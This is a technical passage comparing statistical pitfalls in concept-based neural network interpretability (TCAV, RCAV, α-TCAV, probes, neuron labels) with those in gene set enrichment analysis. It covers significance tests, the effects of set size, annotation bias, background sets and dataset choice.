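More computing time doesn't have the same effect on the permutation test in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, which is part of a method called RCAV. The analyst shuffles the labels that show which image belongs to which concept, fits a CAV to the shuffled groups and calculates its score. After doing this many times, typically 500, the analyst computes

p = (number of shuffled scores at least as far from 0.5 as the real score) / (number of shuffles)

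If the shuffled scores were spread evenly from 0 to 1, a real score of 0.52 would have a p-value of about 0.96, whether the analyst used 500 shuffles or 50,000. Extra shuffles make this p-value more precise but don't push it towards zero. With a t-test, extra shuffles can push the p-value towards zero because the test compares averages. The researchers also found that the shuffled scores did not follow a normal distribution.

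RCAV changes the score as well as the test. It moves the activations a fixed distance along the CAV and measures the change in the class probability, instead of using a gradient. To separate the effects of the two changes, the researchers tried each score with each test on textures and great white sharks, which seem unrelated. The table shows the share of significant results before correction for multiple testing.

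| Test | RCAV score | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | 13% | 60% |
| Random directions | 40% | 80% |
| t-test | 93% | 100% |

With the RCAV score, replacing the t-test with the permutation test cut the rate from 93% to 13%, and correcting for multiple tests then cut it to zero, so most of the improvement came from changing the test. These percentages may come from very few tests, though. They are all multiples of one fifteenth, which would fit three textures at five layers, and 13% would then be two results out of 15. Those 15 results would also share a network and a set of shark photographs, so they would not be independent trials of the method.

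The new score, RCAV, gives a better estimate than TCAV. The researchers trained a network on images of lymph nodes, changed the contrast of each test image by 3% and recorded how much the prediction changed. They then checked how often each method correctly ranked two images by the size of this change. Depending on the layer, RCAV was right 83% to 92% of the time and TCAV 45% to 70%, compared with 50% for guessing.

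The permutation test improves the inference, but it treats each image as an independent unit. If the striped photographs include ten pictures of the same shirt, shuffling scatters them across the groups, and the shuffled CAVs will vary less than they should. Shuffling genes has the same effect when the genes in a set are correlated. A better test would shuffle related photographs as a block.

### Why more random photographs may not steady the score

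Using more random photographs in each run also makes TCAV more reliable. Wenkmann and Garreau proved that, with the concept photographs fixed, the variance of a CAV falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random photographs. They found the same pattern in experiments with images, text, tables and models that combine images and text. The variance of each photograph's sensitivity also falls as 1/N.

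In most of Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments, the variance of the TCAV score stayed roughly constant as N grew. They attribute this to "borderline points", which are inputs whose sensitivity is at or near zero. The sign of that sensitivity can keep flipping even as the CAV becomes more precise.

The sensitivities of borderline inputs can also change sign together, because the inputs share a CAV. Suppose 70 out of 100 zebra photographs have clearly positive sensitivities and 30 are borderline. If the 30 changed sign independently, the score would have a standard deviation of about 0.03. If they all changed together, the score would be either 0.7 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The variance is 30 times larger in the second case, which matches the VIF of 30 for 30 perfectly correlated signs.

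If an input's sensitivity is small but not zero, the sign of its estimate does eventually settle as random photographs are added. Suppose the true sensitivity is a twentieth of the standard deviation that a single random photograph would contribute. The estimate then has the correct sign 69% of the time with 100 random photographs, 94% with 1,000 and almost always with 10,000. The experiments used at most 300, so some of the plateau may reflect slow convergence.

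Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing the random photographs among many runs of modest size and averaging the scores to get a stable TCAV score. The variance falls as 1/s, where s is the number of runs. If the goal is instead a stable direction, such as one used to steer a model, they recommend a single large run that uses the difference of means.

Both recommendations improve the estimate for a fixed set of concept photographs. Neither makes the t-test a better guide to whether stripes matter, and adding runs makes false confidence more likely. The 1/N rule also stops applying if the striped photographs vary. With the difference of means and equally variable groups, the variance is then proportional to

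1/(number of striped photographs) + 1/(number of random photographs)

With 30 striped and 30 random photographs, raising the number of random photographs to 3,000 only halves the variance, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the 30 striped photographs.

### Replacing yes-or-no votes with smooth ones

Schnoor and colleagues change the score to address the borderline inputs. In α-TCAV, an input with sensitivity S contributes Φ(αS) instead of 0 or 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and α controls how sharply the contribution changes around S = 0. A strongly positive sensitivity still contributes nearly 1, while a sensitivity close to zero contributes about 0.5. As α grows, the score approaches the ordinary TCAV score.

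They derive two values of α. One, α†, makes the vote equal to the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, assuming that the estimate is normally distributed and that all true values were equally plausible beforehand. To calculate this probability, the analyst divides each input's estimated sensitivity by its standard error (how much the estimate would vary with new CAVs) and applies Φ to the result.

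The next table applies this to the earlier example, in which a new random batch lowered the TCAV score from 0.8 to 0.6. Every sensitivity is assumed to have a standard error of 0.4.

| Zebra photograph | Sensitivity, first batch | Smooth vote | Sensitivity, second batch | Smooth vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.84 | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.00 | 1.4 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.69 | −0.2 | 0.31 |
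| 4 | 1.8 | 1.00 | 2.4 | 1.00 |
| 5 | −1.0 | 0.01 | −0.4 | 0.16 |
| Average | | 0.71 | | 0.69 |

Photograph 3 still changes sign, but its vote moves from 0.69 to 0.31 instead of from 1 to 0.

The other value, α\*, gives the same average score as splitting the photographs into s batches and averaging the batch scores. It needs only one CAV, and Schnoor and colleagues calculate that it reduces the variance by about a third. To use it, the analyst also divides each standardised sensitivity by √(s − 1) before applying Φ. With five batches, the scores in the example would be 0.67 and 0.71.

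#### The case against splitting the sample

Schnoor and colleagues disagree with the advice to spread a fixed number of photographs over many CAVs. Smaller batches give noisier CAVs, which pull the average score towards 0.5. Suppose a zebra's true sensitivity to stripes is two standard errors above zero when the CAV is fitted to 400 photographs. The estimated sensitivity will then have the correct sign 98% of the time. This falls to 84% if the analyst splits the photographs into four batches of 100, and to 69% with 16 batches of 25. The zebra's expected score therefore drops from 0.98 to 0.69, and stripes appear to matter less only because of how the analyst divided the data.

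Splitting also doesn't always reduce the variance. In this example, the variance is 0.022 with one CAV, 0.033 with four and 0.013 with 16. Wenkmann and Garreau's advice works best for inputs close to zero, where a single vote is already nearly random and noisier CAVs can hardly make it worse. The smooth score helps with those inputs without weakening the evidence from the others, so it is the better choice when the analyst can estimate the standard errors well.

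#### Results on bird photographs

Schnoor and colleagues tested the methods on bird photographs, using ten visual attributes, ten species and sample sizes of 40, 160 and 400. For each combination, they drew new photographs and refitted the CAV 250 times. Ordinary TCAV had the most variable scores and α\*-TCAV the least. The variance fell as the sample size N grew for every method, including ordinary TCAV, but generally more slowly than 1/N. The plateau that Wenkmann and Garreau found therefore does not always occur.

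Smoothing hardly changed how the attributes ranked. Its main benefit is a steadier score, which matters most when an analyst reports a single number or compares two concepts with similar scores. Schnoor and colleagues repeated the experiment with three network seeds, but all three networks shared the same pretrained layers and differed only in the final part, so the results are weak evidence about networks trained from scratch.

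The standard errors in α-TCAV can reflect variation in both the concept photographs and the random ones, so they support a broader claim than repeated runs with the same concept photographs. But the votes still share one CAV, and Schnoor and colleagues warn against treating them as independent when estimating the uncertainty of the class average. A smooth score of 0.9 is not a p-value, and smoothing cannot correct a CAV that represents something other than the concept.

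α-TCAV therefore improves the estimate but doesn't replace a significance test. An analyst could combine it with RCAV's permutation test by calculating the smooth score for the real striped photographs and for each shuffled group, then ranking the real score among the shuffled ones.

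## How the size of the set changes the result

If 10% of the genes in a set have changed in a disease, the set may be highly significant or far from significant, depending on how many genes it contains. A concept's size also affects its test result, but "size" can mean at least four things here, and each needs a different control.

### Equal enrichment and unequal p-values

The earlier study measured 10,000 genes and flagged 500, or 5%. Suppose one set has 20 genes, two of them flagged, and another has 200 genes, 20 of them flagged. In both sets, 10% of the genes are flagged, twice the overall rate, but the hypergeometric test gives p-values of 0.26 for the small set and 0.0024 for the large one. A random set of 20 genes contains one flagged gene on average and often has two or more by chance, while a random set of 200 contains ten on average and rarely has 20 or more.

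The next table shows how many flagged genes a set needs to be significant. The last column gives the chance of reaching that number if each gene in the set has a 10% chance of being flagged, independently of the others.

| Genes in the set | Flagged genes needed for p < 0.05 | Share of the set | Chance of reaching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 20% | 13% |
| 200 | 16 | 8% | 86% |
| 2,000 | About 115 | Just under 6% | Over 99% |

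The set of 2,000 can pass the test with a flagged share barely above the overall 5%, a difference that may have no biological importance. The set of 20 will usually fail even though its genes are twice as likely to be flagged as genes overall. Its result is also unstable, because the p-value is 0.016 with four flagged genes and 0.075 with three. In the set of 200, going from 20 flagged genes to 19 raises the p-value only from 0.0024 to about 0.005.

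Tests that use averages behave similarly. Maleki and colleagues describe a method called PAGE, which calculates

z = (set average − overall average) × √m / σ

where m is the number of genes in the set and σ is the standard deviation across all genes. If the set average is a tenth of a standard deviation above the overall average, z is 0.45 for 20 genes, 2.0 for 400 and 4.5 for 2,000. Part of this growth comes from treating genes as independent. With an average correlation of 0.05, the variance inflation factor would bring the z of 4.5 back down to about 0.45.

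In *Toward a gold standard for benchmarking gene set enrichment analysis*, Geistlinger, Csaba and colleagues (2020) measured the effect of size by drawing 100 random sets at each of seven sizes, from 5 to 500 genes, and testing them on data from patients with two types of leukaemia. GlobalTest and SAM-GS flagged every set of more than 50 genes. The results of two other self-contained tests, GSVA and ROAST, did not depend on size in this way, and Geistlinger and colleagues recommend them to analysts who want a self-contained test.

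*Improving gene set analysis of microarray data by SAM-GS* required that a set's size not greatly alter its significance under any method. This is reasonable for sets in which no gene is associated with the disease. But when half the genes are, a larger set contains more evidence, and a test that does not use that evidence wastes data.

Findings differ on which set sizes some tests favour. GlobalTest favoured large sets in the leukaemia data, but Mubeen and colleagues cite another comparison in which it favoured small ones. That comparison included sets of nearly 2,000 genes. GlobalTest works poorly when only a few genes in a set differ, which may be common in sets that large.

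### Broad and narrow versions of one pathway

Curators also disagree about where a pathway begins and ends. *Pathway size matters* (Karp, Midford and colleagues, 2021) compared two databases of *E. coli* pathways. EcoCyc usually gives each biological process its own pathway, while KEGG combines related processes into large maps. In 69 pairs of matching pathways, the KEGG version was about 3.5 times as large on average.

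For example, EcoCyc has a 13-gene pathway for making pyrimidine deoxyribonucleotides, which are building blocks of DNA. The KEGG map that covers it has 51 genes. If an experiment flagged only two genes, both in this pathway, the p-value after correction for multiple tests would be 0.046 with EcoCyc and 0.107 with KEGG. If it flagged all 13 genes and no others, the uncorrected p-values would be 2.0 × 10⁻³⁰ and 3.5 × 10⁻²¹, a gap of nine orders of magnitude. This larger gap matters less in practice, because both p-values are far below any usual significance threshold. Karp and colleagues reply that researchers also use the size of a p-value to judge how important a pathway is, but p-values are a poor way to compare pathways of different sizes.

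The smaller set has the lower p-value here because both sets have the same *number* of flagged genes. In the first example, they had the same *fraction* of flagged genes, so the larger set had the lower p-value. The extra genes in the broad map dilute the signal if only the narrow process has changed, but they add evidence if everything in the map has changed equally. Karp and colleagues calculate that a KEGG pathway typically needs 1.3 to 2.0 times as many flagged genes as its EcoCyc counterpart to reach the same p-value.

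A significant result for a broad pathway is also harder to interpret. KEGG's "glycine, serine and threonine metabolism" pathway covers 21 processes, so a significant result could mean that one process changed a lot or that single genes changed in many of them.

Using narrow pathways also has a drawback, since it means more tests. Karp and colleagues corrected for 354 pathways in EcoCyc and 119 in KEGG, so the correction was about three times as strict for EcoCyc. Mubeen and colleagues add that small pathways can produce very long lists of results.

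### Size limits, normalised scores and matched sets

The simplest remedy is to exclude very small and very large sets. Mubeen and colleagues suggest limits such as 10 and 500 genes. Geistlinger and colleagues used 5 and 500, while *Placenta-Specific Transcripts Containing Androgen Response Elements Are Altered In Silico* used 15 and 2,000. All of these limits remove extreme cases but would keep both the sets of 20 and 200 in the first example.

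Another remedy is to adjust the score. Maleki and colleagues describe an example by Damian and Gorfine that shows why the original version of GSEA needed this. Suppose a ranked list has a set of 10 genes at the top, then a set of 50, then a set of 40, and only the set of 10 is truly enriched. The original GSEA gave the sets scores of 30, 40 and 0, in that order, so the set of 50 came first. In the later version, where the rises in the running sum add up to 1, the set of 10 scores 1 and the set of 50 scores 0.8.

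Small sets still get high scores by chance more often, so GSEA also reports a normalised enrichment score. This is the set's score divided by the average of its shuffled scores with the same sign, as *Mating and ecdysone signaling modify growth, metabolism, and digestive efficiency* explains. If a small set scores 0.6 and its shuffled scores average 0.4, its normalised score is 1.5. A large set that scores 0.45, with a shuffled average of 0.2, gets 2.25 and ranks higher. Normalising makes sets of different sizes easier to rank, but it can't give a small set more power. It also doesn't change a set's own permutation p-value, because it divides the real and shuffled scores by the same number.

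Analysts can also compare a set with random sets of the same size, as Venet and colleagues did with cancer signatures. This accounts for size without a formula, but random genes are usually less correlated than those in a curated set. Maleki and colleagues warn that the usual 1,000 or so random sets may be too few to give reliable p-values for large sets.

### Neural networks wired with random pathways

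Size-matched controls can also test whether biological knowledge improves a neural network. In a pathway-informed network, each gene connects only to the units for pathways it belongs to, so a unit can have a name such as "cell cycle". *Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration* (2025) lists 70 of these models.

The wiring removes almost all the connections that an ordinary network would have. The colorectal cancer model in *Pathway-Masked Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks Yield an Interpretable Transcriptomic Score* (2026) keeps only 0.44% of the possible links between genes and pathways. Having fewer connections can itself help a network generalise, particularly when there are few patients. *Biology‐informed neural networks learn nonlinear representations from omics data* (2026) cites an early biologically wired network that outperformed fully connected ones, but that comparison cannot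 separate the benefit of biology from the benefit of sparsity.

In *Sparsity is All You Need*, Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025) separated the two by replacing the real pathways with random ones. They kept the number of genes in each pathway and the total number of links, but shuffled which genes belonged to which pathway. They tested 15 published models on the kinds of data the models were built for. The datasets ranged from 112 samples with 2,200 features to almost 199,000 samples with 1,278 features. They ran each model 20 times, each time with a new random split into 80% training and 20% test data. The table shows six of the models.

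| Model | What it predicts | Measure | Real pathways | Random pathways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASNet | Long or short survival | AUC | 0.600 | 0.608 |
| PathGNN | Long or short survival | AUC | 0.693 | 0.687 |
| PINNet | Alzheimer's disease | AUC | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| DeepKEGG | Cancer recurrence | AUC | 0.892 | 0.897 |
| MPVNN | Cancer survival | C-index | 0.632 | 0.645 |
| PathDNN | Drug sensitivity | R² | 0.801 | 0.806 |

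AUC and the C-index measure how well a model ranks patients, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. R² is the share of variation the model explains. The random version was significantly better for DeepKEGG, MPVNN and PathDNN, and there was no significant difference for the other 12 models. Caranzano and colleagues also tried 30 different random wirings in five of the models, with similar results.

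The evidence that random pathways are *better* is weak. The 20 runs reuse the same samples, so they are not independent, and the three average differences are small. Results also varied between cancers. With MPVNN, random pathways did much better for colorectal cancer (0.746 against 0.651) and much worse for liver cancer (0.598 against 0.710). The finding that real pathways gave no general advantage is more convincing, because it held across many models and kinds of data.

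The control doesn't preserve the number of pathways each gene belongs to, which is an important mismatch. In real databases, a few genes belong to many pathways. Random wiring spreads the links more evenly, which may help the network use genes that curators have neglected. A stricter control would swap links in pairs. If gene A belongs to pathway 1 and gene B to pathway 2, the swap puts A in pathway 2 and B in pathway 1, so every gene and every pathway keeps the same number of links.

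Caranzano and colleagues also tested whether real pathways help the network find relevant genes. Of DeepKEGG's 100 most important features, 21 were known tumour-related genes when the network used real pathways, and 20 were when it used random ones. Finding known disease genes is therefore not evidence that the pathway structure contributed. A model's accuracy also does not show that a unit's name describes what the unit does, because models with units wired to random genes predicted equally well.

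*Benchmarking computational methods for multi-omics biomarker discovery in cancer* (2026), a later comparison, is more favourable to real pathways. Its two best methods, DeePathNet and DeepKEGG, both use pathway knowledge, which the paper credits with reducing overfitting. But the methods also differ in architecture, and DeepKEGG is one of the three models that did slightly better with random pathways.

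### Four meanings of a concept's size

Concepts have no single equivalent to the number of genes in a set. The table lists four quantities that people might call a concept's size.

| Meaning of size | Effect of increasing it | What a matched control must hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Number of example images | The CAV varies less | The numbers of concept images and contrast images |
| Number of features or directions in a group | Removing the group tends to change the output more, while the group's average score varies less | The number of features, and how often and how strongly they are active |
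| Length of a vector added to the activations | The output changes more | The length, and the layer and positions where the vector is added |
| Breadth of the concept | The direction averages over more kinds of example | The share of inputs that show the concept, and how varied they are |

**Example images.** TCAV uses only the signs of the sensitivities, so a concept whose images barely differ from random ones can get an extreme score if there are enough example images. Suppose every zebra photograph has the same gradient, and the concept images differ from the random ones by a tenth of a standard deviation along that gradient. If the analyst uses the difference between the two groups' means as the concept direction, the expected TCAV score is 0.65 with 30 images in each group, 0.89 with 300 and almost 1 with 3,000.

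Unlike concept CAVs, random CAVs don't converge on one direction as images are added, because two random groups have no true difference. Adding images shrinks the difference between their averages but doesn't make its direction more consistent. More images therefore make a real difference easier to detect, even a trivial one. To compare 300 photographs of stripes with 30 of dots, an analyst should first draw subsets of 30 from the striped photographs.

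In a layer with d dimensions, k random directions at right angles to each other capture, on average, k/d of the gradient's squared length. With 1,000 dimensions, one direction captures 0.1% and 50 capture 5%. A group of 50 stripe features should therefore be compared with random groups of 50, not with single features. The random features also need to be active often enough, because removing an inactive feature changes nothing.

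**Vector length.** For small steps, the change in the output is roughly the length of the added vector times the output's sensitivity to its direction. Suppose the sensitivity is 0.4 for stripes and 0.1 for a random direction. A stripe vector of length 1 raises the score by about 0.4, but a random vector of length 10 raises it by about 1, so the random direction appears to matter more. Length doesn't affect the TCAV score, but it matters for steering vectors. The difference of means has a different length for each concept, so analysts need to rescale the vectors before comparing them. They should also try several lengths, because the change in the output is no longer proportional to length when the steps are large.

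Testing a broad concept can hide the effects of its parts, as with KEGG's broad maps. Suppose an analyst broadens "stripes" to "patterns" by using equal numbers of striped, dotted, checked and meshed images. With the difference of means, the sensitivity to patterns before scaling is the average of the four separate sensitivities. If every zebra photograph has a sensitivity of 0.4 to stripes and −0.2 to each of the others, the average is −0.05, so the TCAV score is 1 for stripes and 0 for patterns.

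### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

Breadth also matters when researchers name a neuron or an SAE feature. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) examines 18 measures of how well a label describes the inputs that activate a unit. These measures don't test whether the unit affects the output.

They give the example of a neuron that responds to pets. Of six pictures, it is active for two dogs and a cat, and inactive for a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Recall is the share of the pictures activating the neuron that fit the label. Precision is the share of the pictures fitting the label that activate the neuron. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pictures that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one of these.

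| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall is perfect for both "pet" and "animal", even though "animal" is too broad. Precision is perfect for "pet" but also for "dog" and "cat", which are too narrow. Only "pet" has a perfect IoU.

Oikarinen and colleagues used two checks to test measures of how well a concept matches a unit. The missing-label check starts with a correct concept and randomly deletes about half of its labels, which makes the concept too narrow. The extra-label check adds the label to random other inputs until about twice as many have it, which makes the concept too broad. A good measure should give a lower score in both cases. A measure passed if its score fell by more than 0.001 for over 90% of units, both in real vision and language models and in simulated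 units that matched their concepts perfectly.

Recall failed the extra-label check because it didn't decrease for any unit. Its denominator is the number of activating inputs, which the labels don't affect, and adding labels can't reduce the number of activating inputs that fit the concept. Precision failed the missing-label check. Random deletion removes about half of the labelled inputs and about half of the labelled inputs that activate the unit, so the ratio stays roughly the same. Precision decreased for 46% of the real units, as expected from chance variation, and for none of the simulated ones.

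Researchers often test a neuron's label by showing people the images that activate the neuron most strongly and asking whether the label fits them. This measures only recall, so a label such as "animal" can get a perfect score for a neuron that responds only to dogs.

Only five of the 18 measures passed both checks: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision-recall curve. Most of the others failed because they work poorly for rare concepts. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 inputs show a concept and the same 10 activate the unit. Adding the label to 10 more inputs lowers accuracy only from 1 to 0.999 but halves the IoU.

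The choice of inputs can also make a good measure unreliable. Some studies of language models calculate correlation on a sample in which half the inputs are the unit's strongest activators and half are random. In the extra-label check, correlation fell for 99.9% of real units with ordinary random sampling but for only 60% with this mixed sampling.

Random changes to labels are artificial, since a person is more likely to write "animal" instead of "dog" than to add unrelated pictures. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the extra-label check with real broader categories and got almost identical results. They also tested how well each measure separated correct from incorrect labels for units with known functions. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation scored 0.88, IoU 0.81, precision 0.80 and recall 0.67. Precision did almost as well as IoU despite failing a check, so the checks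 reveal a measure's bias better than they predict how often it will choose the wrong label.

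## Who chose the concept and its examples

Curators decide which genes belong to a set, and analysts decide which photographs count as striped. Statistical tests do not check these decisions. If the genes or photographs also share some other property, that property can make the result significant, even if the rest of the analysis is correct.

### Well-studied genes and neglected ones

Many gene sets come from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary of gene functions. Curators read published experiments and attach terms such as "cell adhesion" to the genes involved. Genes that share a term form a set. Ryan, Sahay and colleagues (2025), in *Pathway Analysis Interpretation in the Multi-Omic Era*, counted more than 1,000 terms for one gene, two for another and none for 611 protein-coding genes. A test based on these sets can't find a role for any of the 611, however strongly a disease affects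 them.

Haynes, Tomczak and Khatri (2018), in *Gene annotation bias impedes biomedical research*, measured this inequality with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n × Σᵢ xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the number of annotations for gene i, and n is the number of genes. G is 0 if every gene has the same number of annotations and close to 1 if one gene has nearly all of them. For four genes with 1, 1, 2 and 8 annotations, G is 44/96, or 0.46. For human genes in the Gene Ontology, G rose from 0.25 in 2001 to 0.47 in 2017.

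That calculation leaves out genes with no annotations. The number of annotated genes grew from 9,664 to 17,314 over the period, out of about 20,700 protein-coding genes. If the unannotated genes counted as zeros, the coefficient would have fallen from roughly 0.65 to 0.56 because curators reached so many more genes. Annotations still became more unevenly distributed among the genes that had any.

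Haynes and colleagues blame the way researchers follow up their results. When an experiment flags hundreds of genes, researchers run a gene set test to interpret them, which leaves out any flagged genes without annotations. They then study the flagged genes that belong to significant sets, and their papers add annotations to genes that already had some.

To see whether this affects what gets published, Haynes and colleagues combined expression data from more than 41,000 patients with 104 conditions. The number of papers linking a gene to a disease did not correlate with the strength of the expression evidence (−0.003). It correlated only weakly with the gene's number of annotations (0.11), so annotation counts explain little of what researchers choose to publish. Some genes matter to a disease without a change in their expression, and Haynes and colleagues give BRCA1 in breast cancer as a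 possible example.

The inequality has hardly eased since. *A longitudinal analysis of function annotations of the human proteome* (Phan, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) tracked experimental annotations of human proteins from 2013 to 2022. The Gini coefficient was between 0.4 and 0.65, depending on the measure, and changed little over the decade. The exception was a group of 7,831 proteins already annotated by 2013, for which the coefficient for knowledge of molecular function fell from 0.59 to 0.51.

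Phan and colleagues also weighted each term by how specific it is, because raw counts can mislead. Large-scale experiments gave the protein huntingtin about 900 annotations, but most record only that it binds to some other protein, and together they carry very little information. Publications were even more unequally distributed than annotations, with a Gini coefficient of 0.87 in 2013 and 0.85 in 2022. The number of publications on a protein up to 2013 closely predicted its rank for new publications (a correlation of 0.94).

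### One ranking for thousands of diseases

Unequal annotation can make a method look successful when it has learned nothing specific. In *The Impact of Multifunctional Genes on "Guilt by Association" Analysis*, Gillis and Pavlidis (2011) ranked all human genes by how many Gene Ontology groups they belonged to, giving more weight to small groups. They used this one ranking to predict the members of each of 4,069 sets of disease genes.

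The average AUC was 0.76, against 0.5 for guessing. For Alzheimer's disease it was 0.78, compared with 0.74 for a machine learning method that used data on which proteins interact. The ranking contained no information about any particular disease. (It scored 0.90 on the Gene Ontology groups themselves, but that result is circular because the ranking was built from those groups.)

Gillis and Pavlidis offer several explanations for why genes with more annotations are linked to more diseases. Researchers may propose well-known genes as disease candidates more readily, a link to a disease may lead to more annotations, or genes with many functions may really contribute to more diseases. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations. In all three cases, a gene list that contains many well-annotated genes will overlap with many disease sets, so overlap with any one set is weak evidence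 that the list is related to that disease.

Biologists often predict a gene's function from its partners in a network of interacting genes, but a gene with many functions tends to have many partners. In one protein network, ranking genes by number of partners gave an average AUC of 0.63, against 0.70 for a method that used the whole network. To control for this, Gillis and Pavlidis generated 1,000 random networks in which every gene kept its number of partners but the partners changed. One functional group had an AUC of 0.78 in the real network and a p-value of about 0.035, while another had an AUC of only 0.67 but a p-value below 0.001. The evidence for the first group was weaker despite its higher AUC because its genes had so many partners that random networks also did well.

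### Genes that could never have been flagged

A competitive test also depends on its background set. Suppose 400 of 20,000 genes belong to a set for energy production. Muscle uses only 10,000 of the genes, including all 400. If an analyst flags 500 muscle genes at random, about 20 will belong to the set.

The analyst would expect only 10 among 500 genes drawn from all 20,000, and the hypergeometric test gives a p-value of about 0.003. If the 500 are drawn from the 10,000 genes that muscle uses, the expected number is 20 and the p-value is about 0.5, so the first result reflects only that the sample came from muscle.

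*Multiple sources of bias confound functional enrichment analysis of global -omics data* (Timmons, Szkop and Gallagher, 2015) describes two published studies with this problem. In one, researchers took muscle samples before and after bed rest and ran about 40,000 t-tests without correcting for multiple testing. At a threshold of 0.05, that many tests would flag about 2,000 genes by chance. The flagged genes were enriched for metabolism and protein pathways. This matched what biologists knew about unused muscle, so the researchers took it as support for their list. But almost any list of genes active in muscle would have given a similar result.

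Measurement introduces bias, as does the choice of tissue. Measuring devices cover some kinds of gene better than others, and some genes give such unreliable signals that they never register a change. Timmons and colleagues recommend a background set of only those genes that the tissue expressed and the experiment could measure reliably. In their experience, using such a set often weakens or removes the significant results.

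The remedy is imperfect because the list of detectable genes depends on the technology. Timmons and colleagues detected about twice as many genes in fat cells with one type of microarray as a published study found by sequencing RNA. They also advise researchers to publish the background list, since some commercial databases change theirs so often that nobody can repeat an old analysis.

### Gene length as a hidden property

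Even with the right background, genes in a set may share a property that affects how well they can be measured. RNA sequencing breaks RNA copies into fragments and counts the fragments, so a long gene produces a higher count than a short one with the same activity. A common correction divides the count by gene length, which assumes length has the same effect in every sample.

*Recurrent functional misinterpretation of RNA-seq data caused by sample-specific gene length bias* found that in 30 of 35 datasets, the measured change in gene expression between treated and untreated samples was correlated with gene length. To check whether this was biology or an artefact, the researchers compared replicates, which are samples from the same condition and should show no systematic difference. The correlation was still there, and gene set enrichment analysis (GSEA) regularly reported hundreds of enriched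 gene sets. They used the version of GSEA that shuffles genes, so correlation between genes may explain some of these results. The sets most at risk of being falsely reported had unusually short genes, such as those for ribosomes, or unusually long ones, such as those for the material between cells.

Estimating the length effect separately for each sample weakened the correlation in all 30 datasets and removed it in 26. It also eliminated many of the false results while keeping the true ones that the researchers checked. This correction works only if someone suspects that length is causing a bias and has measured it. Comparing replicates is a more general safeguard because it can expose a bias before anyone knows the cause.

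### Striped close-ups and scenes without stripes

An analyst who tests "stripes" on a neural network makes similar choices. They pick a concept with a name because they have to search for pictures of it. The search may return mostly close-ups of fabric and wallpaper, while the random photographs may come from whatever collection was available, such as one of streets, rooms and landscapes. The CAV would then point from scenes towards striped close-ups and may represent the close-up texture more than the stripes.

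Suppose a layer has two units, one responding to stripes and the other to close-up texture. The average activations are (3, 4) for striped close-ups, (0, 4) for plain close-ups and (0, 0) for scenes. The table gives the sensitivity of the zebra score in two networks, calculated using the difference of means scaled to length 1. In network A, the gradient is (0, 0.5), so stripes don't affect the score. In network B, the gradient is (0.5, −0.5), so stripes raise the score and close-up texture lowers it, perhaps because the zebras in the training data stood in open grassland.

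| Photographs compared | CAV | Sensitivity in network A | Sensitivity in network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped close-ups and scenes | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Plain close-ups and scenes | (0, 1) | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Striped close-ups and plain close-ups | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 |

If the gradient is the same for every zebra photograph, the usual comparison with scenes gives stripes a TCAV score of 1 in the network that ignores them and 0 in the network that relies on them. Repeating the comparison with hundreds of random batches doesn't help, because every batch consists of scenes. In the second row, plain close-ups get the same TCAV scores as striped ones, which reveals the problem. The comparison in the third row solves it by using photographs that differ only in stripes.

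Real probes have similar problems. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, fitted probes for 148 kinds of object in ResNet-50. For each object, such as a horse, they collected photographs without horses that the probe had wrongly labelled as horses. They then fitted a second probe with these mistakes as its horse examples. Across all the objects, the second probes were right on 74% of new photographs, compared with 81% for the ordinary ones, even though they were fitted without any labelled examples of their object. The directions of the ordinary and second probes for the same object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. For comparison, the CAVs for "sink" and "toilet", which appear in similar rooms, had a similarity of 0.44.

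Some of that agreement is built in, because the ordinary probe determined the examples for the second one. If the ordinary probe misclassified cows as horses because of their shape, the second probe would learn something about horses too. More direct evidence comes from images that Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues generated to match each direction as closely as possible. The image for "car" contained stretches of road and vegetation.

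### One name, two collections

Curators can give the same name to different lists of genes. Ryan and colleagues report that three databases have sets called "Wnt signaling", with 148, 312 and 135 genes, but only 73 genes appear in all three. A name can also be misleading. Researchers named tumour necrosis factor after an effect they saw in tumours, but it is also involved in inflammation and in signalling between brain cells, so a significant result for its pathway may have nothing to do with tumours.

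Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested how much the choice of photograph collection affects explanations of neural networks. They explained the same scene classifier twice, using labelled photographs from two standard collections, ADE20k and Pascal. One of their methods labels a neuron with the concept whose photographs activate it most. Of 123 neurons, 60 received very different labels from the two collections. For example, one neuron was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

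They also fitted CAVs for 32 concepts that were reasonably common in both collections. The classifiers separated the photographs well, with an average AUC of 0.92 for ADE20k and 0.88 for Pascal. But the two CAVs for the same concept were almost at right angles, with an average cosine similarity below 0.1. The difference in collections may not explain all of this, because in a layer with many dimensions, two CAVs fitted to separate halves of one collection can also differ considerably. The similarity between CAVs fitted to such halves would be the right baseline.

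Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the collections differ in what they show and how often. Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal photographs but 0.5% of those in ADE20k. When they used a simpler method to explain the class "corn field", "dog" was one of the most important concepts with Pascal but not with ADE20k. They recommend using a collection that resembles the network's training data, but acknowledge that few large collections have concept labels.

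### Layers, neighbouring concepts and position

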